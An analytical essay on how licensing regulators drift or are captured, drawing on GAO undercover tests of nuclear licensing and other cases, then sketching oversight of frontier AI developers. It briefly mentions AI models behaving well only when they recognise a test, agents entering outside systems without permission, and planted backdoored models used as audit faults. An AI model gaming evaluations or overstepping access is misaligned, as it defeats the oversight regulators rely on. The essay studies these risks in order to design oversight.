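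Suppose each approval has the same chance, p, of ending in disaster, and one outcome doesn't affect another. The chance of fifteen approvals without a disaster is then (1 − p)^15. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18.

Fifteen approvals without a disaster are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, puts this upper limit at 20%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. A licensing body would need about 59 approvals without a disaster to lower the limit to 5%.

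It is even harder to tell whether the failure rate has changed. Suppose drift has doubled it from 5% to 10%.

| Disasters among 15 approvals | Chance if the failure rate is 5% | Chance if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 21% |
| One | 37% | 34% |
| Two or more | 17% | 45% |

An outsider who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the body has drifted should lower her estimate to about 31% after seeing a clean record. A single disaster should hardly change her estimate, because it is almost equally likely whether or not the body has drifted. She might still learn a lot from an investigation of the disaster, for instance that an examiner had skipped a test.

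Hospital death rates show how a clean record can mislead. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on a study of hospitals where no patient had died from a particular operation. These hospitals later had about the same death rate as others for most of the operations studied, but a higher one for pancreatic cancer surgery (11.2% against 8.7%). They had also performed fewer operations, so patients had had fewer chances to die.

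The 18% is an upper limit on the risk rather than a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that basing decisions on such a cautious figure can backfire, and they recommend combining the record with whatever else is known. For example, an official who would accept a 10% risk but uses 18% as her estimate for the next applicant would refuse everyone, even after fifteen successes in a row.

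### Applications from companies that did not exist

An outsider can learn more by sending the licensing body an applicant it ought to refuse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) this way. The NRC licenses nuclear power plants and the radioactive materials used in medicine, industry and research, though in most states a state agency issues the materials licences instead.

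GAO warned in 2003 that terrorists could exploit weaknesses in this licensing. In late 2006, the NRC gave examiners twelve ways to check that a new applicant was genuine, such as searching for the company online, but examiners could skip them all if they saw no reason for suspicion.

*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how GAO investigators created two companies on paper and sent almost identical applications to the NRC and to one state. Neither company had an office. The NRC's examiner phoned with corrections and asked the company to promise to return its equipment to its office between jobs. The company promised, and got its licence about four weeks after applying. The state's examiner said she would visit the premises first, which her state required for every new licence, so GAO withdrew the application.

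The investigators then altered the NRC licence to remove its limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell them equipment containing radioactive material. GAO did not complete the purchases. However, according to *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC’s Materials Licensing Program* (Woodward, 2017), the original licence covered only a category 4 quantity. Material in this category, the second-lowest of five danger levels, is unlikely to cause permanent injury, so a light check may have seemed proportionate.

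The NRC suspended this licensing programme when it learned of the test, and within two weeks issued new guidance on when examiners should visit or meet an applicant. It also stopped presuming that applicants were honest, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

GAO tried again in 2015 with three companies, this time renting premises for them but leaving the space empty. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that in two cases, officials who visited asked harder questions and the company got no licence. In the third, a state official handed over the licence at the end of a visit to the empty premises. According to a passage of GAO's report quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, the official had accepted promises that the company would build its facilities, hire qualified staff and establish safety procedures once licensed. GAO altered this licence too, and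 again found two willing suppliers.

According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, all three reviewers had used essentially the same guidance. Counting site visits would have given the three regulators the same score. The state that issued the licence later found that its reviewer had not followed all of its procedures, and it revoked the licence.

The NRC then retrained staff and reminded the states to suspend their presumption that applicants were acting in good faith. It had to repeat this instruction after eight years, which suggests that some examiners had gone back to presuming good faith or had never stopped. In 2019, the NRC clarified which applicants must have a visit and added questions about security.

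In its next test, GAO forged licences instead of applying for them, and its invented companies used the forgeries to order material from suppliers. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (GAO, 2022) reports that two American suppliers shipped the material, and that investigators refused the deliveries and had them returned. A foreign supplier contacted the state regulator, which recognised the forgery, although no US rule required the supplier to check. The test therefore showed how easily someone could use a false licence, but not whether examiners were approving unfit applicants.

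NRC staff proposed a rule that would have made suppliers verify such licences with a regulator or through an official database. The commissioners split two to two in March 2024, and the agency dropped the rule the next month, according to the Federal Register (2024). As of June 2026, the NRC had still not added the security features that GAO wanted, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026).

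The commissioners' failure to agree is not good evidence of drift, because the NRC and GAO openly disagree about what the standard should be. GAO may well be right about the danger, but the NRC argued in 2022 that immediate new requirements might disrupt safe medical, academic and industrial work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*. The NRC also counts only early deaths and immediate health effects when it sets security rules, while GAO includes the cost of evacuation and cleanup.

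### What the undercover tests can show

Examiners licensed one of two invented companies in 2007 and one of three in 2015. These numbers are too small to show whether the examiners had improved, and the second test was harder because its companies had premises. GAO likewise warns in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* that the results of 15 fictitious applications for health coverage cannot be generalised to everyone who enrolled.

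A small test can be more conclusive when every attempt succeeds. GAO investigators used fake driving licences to get into truck drivers' drug-testing sites, and succeeded at all 24 they tried. If GAO had picked the sites at random, applying the formula for a clean record in reverse would put the true success rate at 88% or higher.

All the companies GAO invented deserved to be refused, so a regulator that refused everyone would have passed the test. To detect wrongful refusals, GAO would also have to include some qualified applicants, perhaps by asking well-run companies to apply under new names.

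### Signs that can appear before a disaster

Undercover applications are one of several measures that could reveal drift early.

| Measure | Possible sign of drift | How it can mislead, or how officials can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Undercover applications | Examiners license more of the unfit applicants | The invented applicants differ from year to year; staff learn to recognise them |
| Planted faults | Examiners find a smaller share | Someone warns the examiners; the plants are easier to find than real faults |
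| Blind second reviews | A second team rejects more of what the first approved | Both teams have lowered their standard together |
| Approvals bunched before deadlines | More last-minute approvals | Hard cases take longer anyway; officials ask applicants to withdraw and refile |
| Waived conditions | More waivers, or more conditions postponed until after approval | The condition was obsolete; officials rewrite it as advice, so nobody needs a waiver |
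| Planned against completed inspections | Inspectors complete a smaller share | Officials plan fewer inspections or make them shorter |
| Faults that the regulator finds before outsiders do | The regulator's share falls | Outsiders are searching harder; officials record trivial faults to raise their share |

American airports have long used planted faults, with testers trying to carry prohibited items past the screeners. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, found that the pass rates from one of its testing programmes were unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some airports also failed to report required test data between 2009 and 2014. In a later review described by HSToday, GAO found that tests run by TSA's inspection office were generally sound, but that TSA could not ensure the quality of tests run by its officials at the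 airports. Local officials have an interest in their own airport's score, so a licensing body should not let its examiners' managers plant the faults.

Comparing planned with completed inspections would probably not have revealed the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, because the planned hours themselves fell. Supervisors could have worked all of them and still examined the bank much less. An outsider should also compare the plan with earlier plans and with the size of the company.

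The share of an auditor's recommendations that an agency adopts can also mislead. In 2024, GAO reported that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012 on reducing the risk of a dirty bomb. In a June 2026 letter, GAO said the NRC had implemented 100% of the recommendations from five years earlier, compared with 77% across the government. Both figures can be correct because they cover different recommendations, so someone could cite whichever supported their view of the NRC.

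### Testing a body that supervises five to ten developers

Undercover applications would not work well on a body that licenses frontier developers. Officials would know every serious applicant, and nobody can cheaply invent a company with a frontier model and the data centres to train it. Undercover applications could work better on a government that licenses private verifiers. GAO could invent a small verification firm, submit a plausible plan whose tests have a serious flaw, and see whether officials noticed.

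Planted faults could provide stronger evidence than fifteen approvals, because each developer's files can contain several. Suppose an outside auditor plants five faults in the files of each of eight developers, 40 in all. If examiners find 32 one year and only 20 the next, a fall that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming that the faults are equally difficult to find and that finding one doesn't help with the others.

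The auditor could remove a bad test result from a copy of the file, or supply a copy of the model trained to misbehave in one unusual situation. GAO briefs the agency on the results after an undercover test (GAO, 2007). The auditor would have to brief the licensing body before the licensing decision, so that nobody relied on false information. The developer would also need to cooperate, and might warn an examiner it wanted to keep. Telling only one or two of the developer's employees about the test would reduce that risk.

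An auditor could have a second team review an application without seeing the first team's verdict. The auditor could not hide the developer's identity, since an examiner would recognise most of the companies from a few pages. To find out whether both teams had become more lenient, the auditor could also give examiners an old file and compare their decision with the original one. That would work best for security and management, where a weakness from five years ago may still be a weakness. It would work less well for tests of a model's abilities, because examiners might have good reasons to judge the old tests differently now.

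The effect of deadlines is harder to study in AI licensing than in drug approval because there are so few AI companies. Research on medicines covered hundreds of drugs and still left the effect on safety in dispute. A licensing body might make only 20 decisions a year, so an outsider would learn more from reading each approval made near a deadline and checking which steps officials skipped than from statistics.

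**Waivers and inspections** can be assessed without a large sample, because an outsider could examine every one. For each waiver, she would check who asked for it, why officials agreed, and whether any postponed condition was ever met. A rising number of overdue conditions would be a warning even if every waiver had looked reasonable when officials granted it.

**Faults found by outsiders** can help show whether a licensing body is missing more than it used to, if the body dates its own findings. Suppose independent researchers find 15 serious faults in licensed models, and the body had already recorded 10 of them, which suggests that it finds about two-thirds of serious faults. If it had recorded only 5 of the 15 that researchers found the next year, its estimated rate would have halved, even if the researchers had searched harder. With such small numbers, the fall could be due to chance.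 Both estimates would be too high if officials and researchers tended to look for the same easy faults.

Most of these measures require access to the licensing body's files, so outsiders could not have applied them to the secret US reviews of frontier models in 2026. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, for example, outsiders could not tell whether the officials who had reportedly tested the model had been careless or had been looking for something else.

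## Which designs keep a licensing body strict and fair?

An outsider who discovers drift still needs a way to correct it, and by then an unfit developer may already have a licence. When legislators set up a licensing body, they can make drift less likely by deciding who its officials answer to, who pays them and what they can do to a company that breaks its licence conditions. Few of these designs have been tested as well as auditing was in the Gujarat experiment. Most of the evidence compares a single agency before and after a change, which can show that a remedy was not enough but rarely that it worked.

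### Separating promotion from licensing

If a duty to promote an industry makes officials lenient, a legislature can give that duty to another agency. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the 1960s, critics were calling its rules on reactors and radiation too lax. According to *Our History*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and opponents of nuclear power eventually agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. In October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The new regulator, the NRC, had five members and no duty to promote the industry.

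In March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and then license each plant without solving it. The overview in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* blamed the survival of an "old promotional philosophy".

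The problem came up again at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to save the owner money, though the NRC's chairman disputed this. An agency can evidently worry about an industry's profits even when nobody has told it to.

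Congress made a smaller change to the FAA in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. It removed the agency's duty to promote air commerce and made safety its highest priority. But the legislators who negotiated the text wrote that they did not intend to change how the FAA worked. The agency kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aviation, and two decades later it approved the 737 MAX.

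Separation may still have helped both agencies despite these failures. It is cheap, and it spares a director from choosing between two official duties. But a body with no responsibility for growth might ignore the harm from wrongly refusing applicants, so it should at least have to publish how long applicants wait and why it refuses them. The Frontier Act would put the licensing of AI verifiers in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that CAISI, the department's testing centre, already shifted towards standards and innovation in 2025.

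### Who can dismiss the officials, and who pays them?

A president who wants faster approvals, or an approval for a friend, can replace the official who decides. A board whose members serve fixed terms makes this harder, because the president has to remove more people or wait for seats to become vacant. The Supreme Court upheld legal protection against dismissal for board members in 1935. But in 2025 it let President Trump dismiss members of several boards while their lawsuits continued, so a new licensing body could not rely on that protection. Even without it, a board would help somewhat, because outvoted members can publish their objections.

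Boards are also slow. The investigators of Three Mile Island recommended replacing the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator, because they thought the agency lacked clear leadership. An even split can block a decision, as it did when the NRC considered making suppliers verify licences for radioactive material.

If applicants pay the same fee whether they succeed or fail, officials have no financial reason to approve them. But a licensing body can also depend on money from the companies it already supervises. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, which could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15% of the office's budget, according to Senate investigators. The office did little about the faults its own examiners found there before the bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

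A licensing body funded by a levy on six frontier developers would get about a sixth of its income from each, which could make it reluctant to be strict with any of them. Congress could reduce this risk by making the levy compulsory, fixing it for several years and preventing developers from choosing another regulator. It would also have to replace the missing income if a developer closed or lost its licence. These measures would not protect the body if Congress cut its budget.

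### When time runs out

Deadlines protect applicants from officials who would rather not decide. They are less dangerous if a missed deadline leads to an extension instead of an automatic approval. The history of drug approvals suggests that even this kind of deadline can cause decisions to bunch up just before it, especially when an agency loses money by being late. A better rule might let officials extend a deadline once and require them to publish the reason. After that, the applicant could ask a court to order a decision, though not an approval. American courts can already do this when an agency delays unreasonably. Approval of a safe model might take longer under this rule, and officials could still evade it by asking developers to withdraw and reapply.

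Staged licences reduce what officials risk on their first decision. A developer could serve a small group of customers, then apply to serve more once inspectors had seen the model in use. An expiry date makes officials review a licence again even if several years have passed without incident. Both add work, and neither helps if officials treat later reviews as a formality.

A licence may also remain in force after its expiry date. The licence for a reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, expired in September 2013. Because its owner had applied for renewal in time, the reactor ran lawfully for another five years while the NRC decided. An AI developer could likewise keep operating under an expired licence through several generations of models, unless Congress changed the rule that allows this.

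Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose enforcing licence expiry with hardware. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. The second processor could block computations above a set size unless the developer had a current licence. It could also require a software update, say every three months, and stop the chip if the update didn't arrive. A developer's large training runs would then stop if officials did nothing, unlike the reactor at Indian Point, which officials would have had to act to stop.

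The scheme would not prevent an official from renewing every licence without checking it. A late update could stop legitimate work, and whoever controlled the updates would have great power over the industry. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Inspectors who work on site

A regulator that visits once a year depends on the company for most of what it knows. The NRC has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and has traditionally moved them on after no more than seven years. Residents can see a repair going wrong or hear workers complain before anyone writes a report. They can also become used to what they see. Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did not recognise the signs that acid was damaging the reactor.

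Examiners who work inside large banks face a similar risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. He found examiners too deferential, and one employee told him that capture had been visible within three weeks. If that is typical, moving inspectors every few years is too slow to prevent it. Rotation can also remove an inspector just as she begins to understand the company. Replacing a few members of a team each year keeps some of that knowledge, and surprise visits by outside inspectors can check for problems that the resident inspectors have stopped noticing.

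### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models, so it stood to gain from such work.

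Anthropic went further than OpenAI. In October, it gave six METR researchers office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

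Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they examine. But it pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

A separate METR study shows that access can let outsiders estimate how fast a developer is progressing, but redactions can hide the evidence from readers. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the study's terms let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of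 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. So a small team with good access found grounds to disagree with the developer, though redactions kept readers from fully checking those grounds. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that an Anthropic co-founder defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, and a licensing body could address it by reading all the evidence itself and publishing only part of it.

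OpenAI signed up four organisations in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people there for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Another non-profit evaluator, Transluce, agreed to a six-week pilot beginning in December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms:

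- OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get more access.
- Transluce takes no payment and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused.
- It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it breaks OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.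 He is right on the published terms, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

An unpaid evaluator on a short contract still has a reason to please the developer, which decides whether to invite it back. There are also few evaluators, and a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* said that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A licensing body could keep the daily access, choose the inspectors itself and give them the power to call a halt.

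### Sanctions that officials can afford to use

A large developer may find it cheaper to pay a fixed fine of $1 million a day than to comply. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for makers of general-purpose models. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. If skipping an evaluation would earn that developer $500 million, the maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection was above about 42%.

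A young developer might have billions from investors but little revenue, so the law could base fines on revenue or AI spending, whichever is larger. Bigger fines make favouritism more valuable to developers, and politically connected polluters have paid smaller fines than others. A published scale of fines would give officials less room to offer discounts.

When revoking a licence would do too much harm, officials can limit the company's growth instead. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets. Customers kept their accounts, and the Fed maintained the limit for seven years. An AI regulator could similarly block a larger training run.

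A bearable sanction can last too long, because few people suffer enough to demand an end to it. This would happen less often if officials set the conditions for lifting a sanction when they imposed it. Officials may also settle for a bearable sanction when a company deserves to lose its licence, so the law could require a revocation hearing after repeated breaches.

### Published reasons and staff who speak up

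Published reasons let an applicant compare its treatment with a rival's, and court review gives officials a reason to be consistent. Both take time, and publishing some reasons would reveal security weaknesses. Court review can also make officials lenient. A refused developer will probably sue, but the people an unsafe model might hurt are unlikely to, because they usually don't know they are at risk. If officials have to defend only their refusals, approving is easier, much as it is for a patent examiner who can't find a reason to reject.

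Licensing bodies should therefore have to explain their approvals too, and someone should be able to challenge those approvals. Under US nuclear law, people whose interests may be affected by a licence can request a hearing. Opponents can use such hearings to delay a sound plant, so an AI licensing body might allow only a public advocate with access to the confidential file to challenge approvals.

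Employees often know about problems that inspectors miss, but they may fear losing their jobs if they report them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. Two of them believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators.

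Aviation's reporting channel might work better. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The FAA had tried to run the programme itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve with six AI developers, because a single detail might identify the only team that knew it. Employees would also need a legal right to give the licensing body confidential documents, and quick compensation if their employer retaliated. Some would file reports because of a grudge rather than a danger, so inspectors would have to check each claim.

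**Sharing reports among states** could provide a second opinion without a new agency. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange developers' confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If officials in one state had grown complacent, those in another might notice a missing test. However, each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and officials in every state could believe the same misleading report.

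### Making developers insure themselves

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reason to inspect. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes to a shared fund, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Because one operator's carelessness can cost the others money, each has a reason to press the others to be safe, although this effect is hard to separate from that of strict regulation.

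Insurance for AI developers could help if officials were under pressure to ignore a danger, because an insurer might refuse cover or charge more. But insurers price risks well when they have many past claims, and they have none for an AI catastrophe. They might charge a safe newcomer too much, which would have much the same effect as wrongly refusing it a licence, or underestimate a danger that has not yet caused a loss. A very large disaster would also bankrupt them. Requiring insurance makes more sense for break-ins, data theft and other damage that insurers can estimate.

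### A body for six developers

In this hypothetical example, a licensing body supervises six developers, which together apply to release 30 models a year. Its five board members serve staggered six-year terms and have no duty to promote AI. An approval needs three votes.

| Staff | Number | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 54 | Nine at each developer, of whom three move on each year |
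| Licensing reviewers | 36 | Assess applications, but never inspect what they approved |
| Testers | 40 | Test models and try to steal their weights |
| Back-checkers | 20 | Repeat a random fifth of tests and report directly to the board |
| Lawyers and investigators | 20 | Handle incidents, appeals and reports from employees |

At $500,000 a year each, including overheads, the 170 staff would cost $85 million. Another $65 million for computing and outside specialists would bring the total to $150 million, or $25 million per developer. That is about 0.06% of revenue for a developer earning $40 billion. Smaller developers could pay less.

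Resident inspectors read the incident log every day and attend meetings about releases. Each month, they compare the developer's account of its training runs with data-centre records. Every quarter, inspectors from elsewhere arrive unannounced, and once a year testers try to copy the weights. The company licence lasts two years. If it expires, the developer can keep serving existing customers for 90 days but can't release anything new.

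The developer also gets a new review whenever it plans a training run three times larger than its last, so its inspectors don't fall behind as Silicon Valley Bank's did. Mehta proposes a more general rule: controls tighten as a model's computing power, autonomy and reach increase. He would also weight testing hours by how much access the testers had, so 1,000 hours through an ordinary customer connection would count the same as 200 hours with full access. Those weights are placeholders, but they would stop a developer from making up for poor access with more hours.

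Officials have 60 days to decide on a release and can extend this once by 30 days. No model gets approval by default, which risks delaying safe models. In return, a developer can offer a model to 1% of its customers while it waits if the model has passed its security and weapons tests. This risks exposing those customers to an unsafe model.

| Trigger for suspension | What stops | When it can restart | Likelier error |
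|---|---|---|---|
| Developer blocks inspectors for 24 hours | New training runs and releases | When inspectors get access | False refusal, but the developer can end it |
| An AI agent enters an outside system without permission | All use of that model with tools | When repaired controls pass a new test | False refusal, if the test setup was at fault |
| Testers copy the model's weights | Larger training runs | When a second attempt fails | False approval, since existing models stay in use |
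| Developer hides a dangerous test result | New customers and releases | After a revocation hearing | False approval, while the hearing continues |

The director alone can suspend a developer for 72 hours. Three board members can extend the suspension to 21 days, and a panel of three judges with technical advisers must hear an appeal by then. The licensing body has to prove its case, and the suspension lapses if the panel doesn't decide in time. Those two rules protect developers from a mistaken suspension but could let a dangerous developer resume work. For a new release, the developer has to prove its case, so the licensing body refuses approval if the evidence leaves it uncertain. Either side can then go to an ordinary court, and a public advocate can appeal against approvals.

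The number of teams that test each model also affects both errors. Suppose that three of the 30 models are unsafe. A testing team fails 80% of unsafe models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. If teams make their mistakes independently, the expected results per year are:

| Rule | False approvals | False refusals | Total harm, if a false approval is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team decides | 0.60 | 2.70 | 8.1 |
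| Two teams, either can refuse | 0.12 | 5.13 | 6.2 |
| Two teams, both must refuse | 1.08 | 0.27 | 10.0 |
| Two teams, with a third if they disagree | 0.31 | 0.76 | 3.6 |

When two teams assess each model, letting either one refuse a licence stops more unsafe models but also rejects more safe ones, and requiring both to refuse does the opposite. Calling in a third team when the first two disagree makes both errors less common than they would be with a single team, and the body would need to do this for about six models a year. The gain depends on the teams making different mistakes. If a model could recognise a test and behave well for all three, the third team would add delay and almost no safety.
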